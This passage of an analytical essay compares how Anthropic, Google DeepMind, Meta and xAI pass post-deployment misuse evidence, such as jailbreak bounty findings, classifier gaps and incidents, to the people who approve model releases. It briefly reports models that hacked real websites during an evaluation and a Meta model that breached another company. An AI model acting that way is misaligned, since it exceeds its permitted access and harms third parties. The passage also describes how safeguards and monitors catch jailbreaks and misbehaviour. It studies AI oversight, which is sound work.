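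Fixed intervals make lapses easy to detect, whereas an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company was late in doing something "as appropriate". In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

### Events that trigger an earlier analysis

Anthropic must publish an analysis outside the normal schedule in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analyzed. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has publicly analyzed, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

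Both triggers depend on how a new model compares with earlier ones, so a misuse finding about an existing model activates neither, however serious it is. Anthropic describes its approval steps only for full Risk Reports, so the officer's role in an off-cycle analysis is based on the general duty to approve relevant deployment decisions.

In the pathogen case from the discussion of OpenAI, no rule would require Anthropic to do a new analysis either. But a Risk Report would be due within six months even if Anthropic released nothing, and the report would have to cover how well the model's safeguards were working.

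### How misuse evidence can enter a Risk Report

Misuse evidence could reach the officer through five clauses in version 3.4. Each imposes some duty on Anthropic, but none expressly requires it to consider misuse findings.

| Clause | What Anthropic must do | How drafters could still omit a misuse finding |
|---|---|---|
| Other evidence | Document, "as appropriate", the other evidence it considered | They never considered it |
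| Effectiveness of safeguards | Discuss how effective each model's safeguards are | They rely on red-teaming instead |
| Other relevant factors | Document anything else material to its risk analysis | They think it immaterial or have not heard of it |
| Changes in practice | Report noteworthy departures from the practices in the last report | The safeguards ran as described, but an attacker beat them |
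| Threat intelligence | Maintain or improve protections that include it | Staff collect it without passing it on |

The clause on effectiveness is the strongest. Anthropic must also estimate the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards. It would be hard to write an honest account of a classifier in use for months without mentioning the times people defeated it. But the drafters can include those cases only if they know about them, and the policy does not require anyone to tell them.

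Anthropic's commitment on threat intelligence looks promising because its stated purpose is to assess the threat of jailbreaks continually. The commitment appears in a table of planned protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic warns that the specifics may change, and a footnote describes that part of the table as an overview of commitments made elsewhere. The company has promised to keep gathering this information but has not said who must receive it.

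When Anthropic starts using a high-risk model internally between Risk Reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still appears reasonable in light of "any noteworthy new information". Anthropic has no matching rule for public releases. If it did, a serious misuse finding about a released model would be very difficult to leave out of the next report.

The policy's scope also limits what a Risk Report covers. Its four categories of threat are known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. They exclude cyberattacks by users, an omission thezvi finds odd. A case like the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 would have no obvious place in a Risk Report, even if the drafters knew the details.

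### The monitoring rule that version 3 dropped

Anthropic's earlier policy was more specific about evidence from deployment. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that might substantially help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. To meet the ASL-3 standard for deployed models, Anthropic had to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within acceptable risk, and define a process for regularly reviewing the system's performance.

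Requiring Anthropic to specify evidence in advance was valuable because a company that has already seen the results can easily decide they are good enough. Anthropic made a prediction of this kind in 2025 and later quoted it in its first Risk Report. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks (ones that work across a range of harmful questions) to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If they were far more common, Anthropic thought it would very likely notice and consider costly remedies. The prediction gave later reviewers of the safeguards a figure to compare with the record.

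Version 3.0 replaced these rules in February 2026. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must outline how it plans to keep monitoring each risk, but it no longer has to say beforehand what evidence would show that its safeguards were adequate. The general duty to discuss effectiveness at fixed intervals partly replaces the regular review. Anthropic says it found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make. A developer can adapt its argument to attacks that nobody foresaw, but it also chooses the evidence, and can do so after seeing how things turned out.

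The older rule, in version 2.2, does not seem to have prevented Anthropic from cutting back a promising source of misuse evidence. In 2025, the company described "offline monitoring", the analysis of past conversations, as a possible way to identify jailbreaks in actual use and measure how often people discovered them. By February 2026 it had given this work less priority because the results were not "actionable enough". Version 2.2 was presumably still in force when that change happened.

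Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company uses separate documents where legal requirements, such as California's, differ from its policy or go further. Version 3.4 of the policy gives the officer no role in the compliance framework and does not require Risk Reports to include monitoring results from it. The framework could require the company to conduct monitoring, but the officer would receive the results only if the framework itself provided for that.

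### February 2026: jailbreaks counted, users not

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, indicates what the company considers relevant. Its chapter on known chemical and biological weapons uses two main sources of information about attacks.

One is a bug bounty program, which pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants try to get informative answers to eight harmful biological questions that the classifiers should block. An average of more than 100 people a month had taken part since May 2025. They and other outside testers found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. Most of the jailbreaks seemed to make the model less capable, which would make them less useful to someone planning an attack, although Anthropic had done only limited testing of this.

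The other source is what Anthropic calls threat intelligence. Anthropic pays vendors to search hidden parts of the internet for published jailbreaks, markets that sell them, and leaked API keys (the credentials that give software access to a model). Keys from organizations exempt from the biological classifiers are a particular concern. One life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions. In this chapter, threat intelligence does not refer to investigations of Anthropic's own users.

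The vendors had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces, and Anthropic knew of none in public since May 2025. The company acknowledges that the vendors' result is hard to interpret, since there may have been no jailbreaks to find or the vendors may not have got into the right spaces.

Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from these weapons was "very low but not negligible", and the evidence supported keeping that rating. One unfavorable finding was that fixing the privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer than Anthropic had hoped. The company said it was working on faster fixes and would discuss the subject again in its next Risk Report.

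This evidence comes from models in use, and in some respects it is better than a count of banned accounts, because bounty hunters look for weaknesses deliberately, while investigators see only the attackers they catch. But the bounty shows what a paid volunteer can achieve on eight questions, and the vendors look for techniques that people advertise, so both may miss an attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret. Offline monitoring might have detected that attacker, so the decision to give such monitoring less priority matters more than the report's two sentences about it suggest.

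### August 2026: a safeguard failure and a revised rating

Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) after discovering a much larger problem. For almost a year, its biological classifiers had not run on conversations involving outside contractors who gave feedback on its models. This traffic was labeled as internal use. According to thezvi, the gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

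Anthropic then searched those conversations for misuse, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message a person had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who were using the same systems. Deliberate red-teaming accounted for 378 of the other 440. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

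They found no clearly concerning misuse, but identified a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. A red-teaming job would have given that person a ready excuse for asking about weapons, and staff read only a small sample of the red-teaming transcripts.

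According to the same chapter, a few contractors exploited a weakness to obtain an API key for another model, Mythos Preview, and held unrestricted conversations with it. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably weren't working on biological weapons and worries more that someone could have used the model's answers to train a competing model.

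In August, Anthropic also changed its February risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". This is the clearest case so far of post-deployment information changing a conclusion in a Risk Report. Anthropic appears to have changed the rating because the safeguard failed, since the search for misuse had found little. thezvi reports that Anthropic worried mainly about what the gap implied about the likelihood of similar mistakes elsewhere. That is reasonable, because a company that overlooked one such error for almost a year should be less confident that it has found the others.

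The clause on changes in practice fits this case well. In February, Anthropic had described classifiers that monitored conversations in real time, but they were not running for a large group of people. The company had to report such a departure if it was noteworthy, even if it was temporary and unexploited.

Anthropic also raised its rating in the chapter on misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason. thezvi points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

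The ratings "very low" and "low" have no strict definitions, as the newsletter notes, so a change from one to the other could reflect a large or small shift in Anthropic's estimate. The company still concluded that the benefits of continuing its work justified the risks.

The August report also describes how evidence about internal use moves through the company. Automated monitors review part of the models' activity, and a second set of filters removes likely false alarms. The filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also discarded most of the genuine problems. Researchers then read about 50 of the most concerning records a week and escalate them "further as needed", which leaves them to decide when to pass something on. Because people read so few records, the design of the filters largely determines what senior staff could hear about.

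A separate team, Threat Intelligence, holds Anthropic's most detailed files on misuse by customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies.

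Any biological cases the team had closed by 15 July may have been relevant evidence for the August Risk Report, but they could be included only if the drafters asked for them or the investigators offered them.

### How an outsider can check the account

The officer approves a report written by colleagues, and the public sees a redacted version. An outside reviewer with access to the underlying evidence can check whether the published account is fair. METR has done this for the chapters on automated research and misalignment, but not for those on weapons.

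The most thorough example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which concerns AI's own contribution doubling the pace of AI progress.

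Differences between the public and private versions explain much of the disagreement. The public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private data to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

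The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it concealed how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company felt. The same kind of check would be useful for misuse evidence. A reviewer who could read the 62 transcripts could judge whether "no clearly concerning misuse" described them fairly, and how worrying the handful of ambiguous ones were.

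Readers still have to take a good deal on trust. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing. Misuse evidence would probably need heavy redaction too, because a precise description of a working jailbreak is useful to attackers.

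METR had less access for its review of the misalignment chapter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A reviewer with this access can find weak reasoning and unjustified redactions, but would have no way to notice if the drafters had also left a misuse case out of the internal version.

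Outside criticism can affect the text of a risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR then updated its review to account for changes Anthropic was planning. In May, METR (2026) said it expected the public report to change accordingly.

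Most outside review remains optional. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, which could include the chapters on weapons. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi. Anthropic must arrange a full review only when the report both covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and has redactions that prevent outsiders from meaningfully assessing the company's conclusions.

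That obligation may soon apply. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It may still have to decide whether any existing model meets it. Once a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that meets the threshold, Anthropic must share every section, including the chapters on chemical and biological weapons, with at least one outside reviewer. Reviewers must address whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks. AI's acceleration of research would therefore lead to an outside review of Anthropic's evidence on weapons misuse, whether or not anyone had misused a model.

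## Revising the safety case: Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's decision-makers receive evidence mainly through a document called a safety case. Before the company releases a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, staff must write a safety case, and a governance body must accept its argument. If staff later make a material change to the safety case, they must send the new version to a governance body. But if they decide not to change it in response to a misuse finding, they don't have to pass the finding on.

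These rules are in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April 2026 and still the latest version Google DeepMind listed in July. The company appears to have no separate document for Californian and European law. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a member of the research group GovAI, tentatively welcomes the single framework, since OpenAI and Anthropic each have two. With one framework, evidence that a regulator requires Google to collect stays under the same set of rules.

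### The councils and what they approved

In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind gave three examples of the "corporate governance bodies" that would approve its plans for a dangerous model: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It joined the names with "and/or", so approval from one council might have been enough. Only the AGI Safety Council had a duty of its own, to periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. Google DeepMind did not assign particular risks to particular councils or name their chairs or members in version 2.0.

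Version 3.0, released in September 2025, no longer names the councils. It gives the power to approve a release to "the appropriate governance function", which could be a council, a department or conceivably one executive. This is less specific than the previous version, although Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced version 3.0 for the company, called it the most comprehensive approach yet to severe risks.

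Version 3.1 has a governance section of only three sentences. In it, Google DeepMind says that it has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing and reducing risks, and that it conducts legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. The GovAI commentary objects that readers still can't tell who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also notes that the text now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind", so the deciding body may be outside the AI lab.

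The three councils may well still do this work. But Google could move it elsewhere without amending the framework, and an auditor would first have to find out which body to audit.

### From an alert to a launch

The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 3.1 sets out a sequence for a model that approaches one:

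1. The model reaches an alert threshold, which the company sets slightly below the critical level. The alert is a warning that the model could reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
2. Staff assess how close the model is, analyze the risk and draw up a response plan. Most plans add safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may adjust the alert threshold instead.
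3. Staff build and test the safeguards and estimate the residual risk. If the model has reached the critical level, they must add a safety case.
4. The governance function decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. Only then can the company release the model externally.

Under version 2.0, the councils also had to review and approve the response plan. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't assign that task to anyone, so the governance body now has a guaranteed role only near the end of the process. However, it must approve more kinds of release. Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case only before a model became generally available, while later versions cover external deployments more broadly. As an exception, the company can skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, but only if the governance function finds the residual risk acceptable.

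Evidence from use could enter this sequence early. An alert threshold may draw on "other sources of information" as well as test results and expert opinion, so a pattern of successful misuse could in principle trigger an alert. It could also enter at the third step, where staff may consider how often people have tried to misuse comparable models. This evidence could support stronger or weaker safeguards. If attempts appear rare, Google DeepMind reasons that the safeguards "would not have to be so strong". This inference is risky because investigators miss some attempts.

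Staff may also compare the model with other developers' models. If a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google DeepMind considers its own release less likely to add to the risk. So even if an investigator proved that criminals had misused Gemini, Google's family of models, the company could reply that they could have done the same with a competitor's product.

### After the launch

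When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 2.0 of its framework, it described staff continuing to review and update both the safeguards and the safety case after release. The framework required updates to the safety case, which "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models", but the company produces both of these inputs itself. A separate sentence on misuse said that the company "should" periodically review its safeguards using information such as misuse incidents, attempted misuse, and statistics from its intelligence and monitoring work. No later version describes the relevant misuse data in as much detail.

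Version 3.0 dropped the periodic review. It also weakened the duty to update, so that safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". But it added a requirement that staff who materially change a safety case send it to the governance function for review. Version 3.1 keeps both provisions and adds that monitoring includes information about incidents in the risk areas the framework covers.

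| Clause | Who must send? | What must they send? | Who must receive it? | When? | What must the recipient do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the safety case (2.0) | No one in particular | Unstated | No one in particular | After deployment, with no interval | Someone must update the safety case |
| Periodic review of safeguards (2.0) | No one in particular | Information such as misuse incidents and monitoring statistics | No one in particular | "Periodically" | Someone should review the safeguards |
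| Updating the safety case (3.1) | No one | Nothing | No one | Unstated | Nothing, though the authors may update it |
| Submitting material updates (3.1) | No one in particular, presumably the authors | The material update | The governance function | After a material update, with no deadline | Review it |
| Review of the whole framework (3.1) | No one in particular | The assessment and any new version | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | At least once a year | Review them |

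Only the annual review has a fixed maximum interval. It must happen sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's compliance with it. But the review covers the framework rather than the risk of a particular model. The company's listed sources for it include research, evaluation results and information from industry forums, but not misuse findings.

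Version 2.0 required staff to keep the safety case up to date, but no council had to look at the updates. Since version 3.0, nobody has been required to revise the safety case, though a governance body must receive any material revisions. A company that imposed both duties, and added misuse findings to the evidence that staff must consider, would have a nearly complete route for post-deployment information to reach its governance body.

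### Whom the duty binds

A duty to keep a safety case current falls on the people who write it, but a council is sure to see their revisions only if it must approve them. Otherwise, the writers could change the argument for releasing a model while the council's approval still rested on the old one. Under version 2.0, for instance, they might have replaced "attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards" with "several attackers have done so, but we have fixed the flaw". The safety case would then have been more accurate, but the council that accepted the original claim would not necessarily have seen the change.

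Even so, a council arguably has a duty to keep reviewing a safety case after accepting it. Accepting the case means accepting that the model is safe enough to have in use, which has to remain true for as long as people can use the model, and a single review can hardly guarantee that. Google DeepMind supports this reading when it describes the process as designed to ensure that residual risk "remains at acceptable levels" and to detect changes that invalidate its assessment.

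The operative clauses are narrower than the stated purpose. An external deployment can "take place only after" the governance function has found the risk acceptable, and a model already deployed externally has met that condition. The stated purpose gives a council good reason to ask for later evidence, but it doesn't oblige anyone to provide it.

The newer resubmission rule settles part of the question, because it gives the governance function something to review. For a misuse finding to get that far under version 3.1, five things have to happen:

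1. The investigators tell the people who maintain the safety case.
2. Those people decide that the finding calls for a revision.
3. They judge the revision to be material.
4. They submit it.
5. The governance function reviews it.

Only the last two steps are required. No clause covers the first, the second is optional, and the third depends on a word that the company has not defined for this purpose. So evidence that the authors consider and dismiss never has to reach the body whose decision it might change. The authors may be right to dismiss it, but because they wrote the original argument, they are not the best people to judge whether it has failed. The rule might also make them slightly reluctant to revise, since a substantial rewrite, unlike a small correction, brings a formal review.

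The review's possible outcomes are also unclear. Before a launch, the company cannot proceed without a favorable decision from the governance function. After a launch, the governance function receives the update "for review", and that review "might result in updates" to the safety case or the residual risk assessment. The company does not promise to decide again whether the risk is acceptable, or to restrict the model during the review, though the governance function presumably has the authority to demand both. This is still more than OpenAI or Anthropic has written down, as neither requires every material revision of the argument about an existing model to go back to its governance body.

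### Models that need no safety case

The resubmission rule applies only to safety cases, which the framework requires only for models at a Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. A model at one of these levels needs a residual risk assessment and approval before release, but not a safety case. The company may update the assessment later, but no clause requires it to resubmit the new version.

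The handling of the pathogen case from the earlier sections would therefore depend on how the model had scored before launch. If the model had reached the critical level for biological weapons, its safety case could be revised, and a material revision would go to the governance function. If it had reached only the tracked level, staff could revise the risk assessment without telling the governance function. If it had reached neither level, the company would have deemed its risk acceptable because the model lacked the necessary capabilities, and there might be no document to revise.

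The finding would matter most in the last of these situations, because it would suggest that the tests had underestimated the model. Yet the rules for reassessment mainly concern new abilities. Google DeepMind fully reassesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A user's discovery of what an unchanged model could already do doesn't meet these conditions. Staff could still consider the discovery under the looser promise to review monitoring "as appropriate".

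Version 3.1 covers cyberattacks even less, since it has no tracked level for them. A model below the critical level for cyberattacks needs neither a safety case nor a residual risk assessment for that risk, regardless of how many attackers are using it.

The company does promise "periodic" risk assessments after a model reaches the other tracked level, which concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. Like OpenAI's reviews of its Research Categories, these assessments could bring in evidence of a model's own misbehavior between launches. They do not cover misuse by customers, and the company does not say how often they will happen or who will receive the results.

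### What the Gemini reports use as evidence

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company reaches a decision in practice. To model the risk of cyberattacks, staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. They asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could automate. They also used threat intelligence to choose a representative set of attacks and identify the skills involved, then worked with an outside firm to build tests of those skills.

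The company therefore used knowledge of real attackers to decide what to test, but judged the model by its test scores. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it past the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulated complete attacks, and the company concluded that it was below the critical level. The report attributes the overall decision to internal and external testing and cites no case of anyone misusing Gemini. Google's threat-intelligence staff publish such cases, so the company had this kind of evidence available.

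Google DeepMind had a better reason to rely on tests for biological and other mass-casualty weapons. It calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. It did use preliminary results from a randomized trial of whether AI systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work. The company considered these results a useful signal about Gemini 3 Pro, even though the trial had used its predecessor. By the same reasoning, the record of how people misused Gemini 2.5 Pro should also count as evidence.

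Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any critical level, so the framework did not require a safety case and the resubmission rule did not apply. Google approved the launch through its "internal decision making processes", and the report does not identify a council.

Google DeepMind needed less evidence for a smaller release in July 2026. According to the model's official description, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), staff compared the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached no critical level, and found no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas. They ran extra cyber tests because earlier models in the series had reached the alert threshold. The company also strengthened safeguards against jailbreaks for cyberattacks and weapons, but it does not say whether attacks by real users prompted this. Specialists in Google's Trust & Safety organization, outside the development team, tried to make the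 model misbehave and passed their main findings to the model team. This is a working route from safety staff to developers, but it carries test results rather than post-deployment information, and it ends with the model team, below the level at which Google accepts risk.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers post-launch monitoring and account enforcement in its chapter on mitigations, alongside model training and trusted access. The report assesses misuse risk through threat models, capability tests and outside testing, and evaluates the safeguards separately for coverage and resistance to jailbreaks. Enforcement records would be most relevant to the evaluation of jailbreak resistance, because they can show which jailbreaks attackers used and what they obtained.

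## Senior leaders and named risk owners: Meta and xAI

Unlike Google DeepMind, which relies on councils, Meta and xAI rely on individuals. Two senior officers at Meta rate the risks of each advanced model and decide whether to release it. xAI's risk owners must reduce the risks assigned to them and watch for serious incidents. Neither company requires its misuse investigators to report their findings to these people, though Meta's officers could receive some of the evidence under several of the company's rules.

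### Meta's two officers

Meta's current rules are in version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, which replaced the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. It covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta counts large-scale fraud as a cyber risk, so evidence about both scammers and hackers is relevant.

In its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version more rigorous, but it also partly relaxed the thresholds. Meta relabeled its two upper risk levels from "Stop" and "Do not release" to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". It may now proceed at either level if validated safeguards bring the risk down to the lowest level, "moderate or lower".

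The new version is more specific about who decides. Staff first test a model without its safeguards, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign it a risk level. After staff have added safeguards and assessed the residual risk, one of the two officers approves the model, asks for more testing or information, or requires more safeguards. Elsewhere, Meta makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval, so the Director alone can probably hold a model back but not release it. Alexandr Wang is the Chief AI Officer, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026).

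Meta does not name a standing council or advisory group for these decisions. It mentions a "centralized review process" involving senior decision-makers, and a multidisciplinary team that reviews the residual risk "as needed". An internal governance function periodically checks the company's risk management practices, and the Board oversees compliance. None of them has a stated duty to judge whether a particular model's risks are acceptable.

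Evidence from use has a clearer place in Meta's launch decision than in OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's. Meta writes that its residual-risk analysis "incorporates" reported incidents from other relevant models, whereas the other two companies list past misuse only among the things they could consider. Meta's own earlier models should count as relevant, since Meta compares each new model with them as well as with other developers' models. But Meta doesn't say who must report an incident or to whom, so a case that investigators closed without reporting it might never enter the analysis.

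Meta also collects evidence from real users before a full launch. In what it calls a controlled deployment, a small percentage of users get the model first, as in an A/B test. Meta must include any risks it observed in the preparedness report it publishes on the model's risks, safeguards and approval. The same rule covers internal use and any other deployment before publication. Meta therefore has a duty to use post-deployment information, although the evidence comes from a short period and a limited group. The duty doesn't guarantee that the officers see the evidence before they decide, because Meta publishes the report "in connection with" the release.

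Meta's preparedness, red-teaming, alignment and AI security teams do this work. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), on Meta's April 2026 model, lists them as its authors. If the people who investigate abusive accounts work elsewhere in the company, someone has to take their findings to these teams.

### What Meta must do after a release

Meta promises to monitor its products for malicious cyber use and for breaches of its safeguards. For chemical and biological risks, it will keep monitoring how well the safeguards work. It does not say who receives the results in either case.

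Meta's firmest rule about existing models is that it will update a preparedness report "promptly" when a change in circumstances materially alters the earlier risk assessment. Its first example of such a change is a model's involvement in a major incident. The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for these reports. Together, these provisions are firmer than their equivalents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

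The duty to update the report still has gaps. Meta does not define a major incident, and no clause requires anyone to tell the Director about one. The Director could also fulfill the duty by describing the incident accurately in the new version, without reconsidering whether Meta should keep offering the model.

Meta describes its incident response in one sentence, which covers identifying incidents from internal and external sources and reporting critical ones "as appropriate". The sentence does not specify a recipient inside the company.

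Whistleblower rules may provide a better route. In April, Meta said it was developing a protocol for employees to report breaches of the framework and any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. All these reports must ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer, the Director and the internal governance function. The protocol is broader than Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its policy. For example, a Meta employee could report a customer who defeated a working safeguard if the case seemed to reveal a substantial danger, and Meta would have to deliver the report to both officers.

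But employees don't have to use the protocol, and the word "ultimately" sets no deadline. They may also be reluctant to use it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but reports that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

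If someone at Meta classed the pathogen case from the earlier sections as a major incident, the company would have to update the model's preparedness report, and the Director would be accountable for the update. If nobody did, the officers might first hear of the case when they assessed the next model, if someone had reported it by then.

Even the stronger rule may not cover an incident during testing. One of Meta's models breached another company after a contractor gave it internet access, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). If that model had no preparedness report yet, there was no report to update, and whether the officers learned of the breach depended on the incident response program. In the same article, Wang said that Meta had not yet had to pause any work but had increased its spending on safety and alignment.

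The only scheduled review is of the framework itself. Meta says its observations of deployed models help it judge whether its safeguards and the framework are adequate. It must update the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework. Both officers confirm the new version. Meta "may" then re-evaluate particular models, so a misuse finding could improve the framework without Meta re-evaluating the model involved.

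### When the weights are public

Meta has long released model weights, and its framework still provides for doing so. Meta put Muse Spark in its Meta AI products and offers version 1.3 through a coding product and an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model. Meta can monitor a model that runs on its own servers. If someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere, the prompts and answers stay on that person's machine or with the company hosting the copy, and Meta has no account to investigate or ban.

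Meta then has to rely more on outside reports of misuse, which might come from a hosting company, a security researcher who finds the model inside malware, the police or a journalist. These sources usually see the consequences of misuse but not the conversation. They may not be able to tell which model a criminal used, especially if someone has retrained and renamed it. Their reports also tend to arrive late.

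This makes a clean record harder to interpret. A company that compared the known incidents for an open and a closed model might wrongly conclude that the open one was safer, since it could not see most of what people did with that model. Meta's residual-risk analysis uses "reported incidents", so it is exposed to this error.

The most useful evidence also depends on whether the model is hosted or its weights are released. For a hosted model, jailbreak statistics show how well the safeguards work. As an example of the standard it applies to more dangerous models, Meta says a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of biological weapons questions, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. Monitoring could show whether users get past the safeguards more often than that standard allows. People who have the weights can train the refusals away,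 so evidence of what the model enabled them to do is more important.

A governance body also has fewer ways to act on the evidence, because it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A late finding can still inform a public warning or the decision to release the next model, but it can no longer protect against misuse of the old one.

Meta treats open and closed releases differently, mainly before release. For a closed model, it considers attackers who can only send prompts. For an open model, it also considers attackers who can retrain it, and Meta itself trains the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the most these attackers could achieve. The extra testing is sensible because Meta can't monitor an open model after release.

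Meta gives no separate rule for collecting evidence after an open release. It promises to monitor for cyber misuse "across our products", which would not include a copy of the model on someone else's computer. Incident response covers external sources, but Meta does not commit to asking hosting companies for reports or to sending outsiders' reports to the two officers.

One provision partly makes up for this. Meta's other example of a change that requires an updated preparedness report is moving a model from closed to open release. A report must include risks observed in earlier deployments, so if Meta first offers a model through its own products and later publishes the weights, the update should include the misuse it saw in the meantime. This is Meta's last chance to use that evidence to keep the weights from becoming public. For a model released openly from the start, Meta might have only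 internal use and small trials to draw on.

### xAI's risk owners

xAI has expanded the role of risk owners through three versions of its rules. xAI (2025) gave them one sentence in the Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, which made them responsible for "proactively mitigating identified risks". The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued two weeks later that the framework did very little to reduce risk and suggested that the company wasn't thinking seriously about catastrophes.

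In December, xAI (2025) reissued the document as the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, written to comply with California's new law. It added requirements that risk owners conduct periodic audits and monitor for critical incidents and imminent threats. The latest version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June 2026 and adopts terms from the European code of practice. It keeps the duty to monitor but no longer mentions the audits. It also drops the 2025 description of the whole framework as procedures that xAI "may utilize" and adds harmful manipulation to the main risks.

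SpaceX acquired xAI between the second and third versions. The acquisition was meant to bring the two companies under one corporate structure, according to GovConWire's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Advance Space-Based Artificial Intelligence*. The developer now also calls itself SpaceXAI, but xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) explains that this is a trading name of XAI LLC, the same legal entity that made the promises in the June framework. xAI does not say in the model card whether risk owners answer to anyone at SpaceX.

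xAI also leaves out who the risk owners are, how senior they are, how many there are and which risks each one holds. It names no other governance body. Its governance section refers only to internal "structures and practices" and to legal and compliance reviews. Meta at least gives job titles, which let an outsider identify one of its two decision-makers.

The June framework lists several sources from which xAI may learn of an incident:

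- its own tests and red-teaming;
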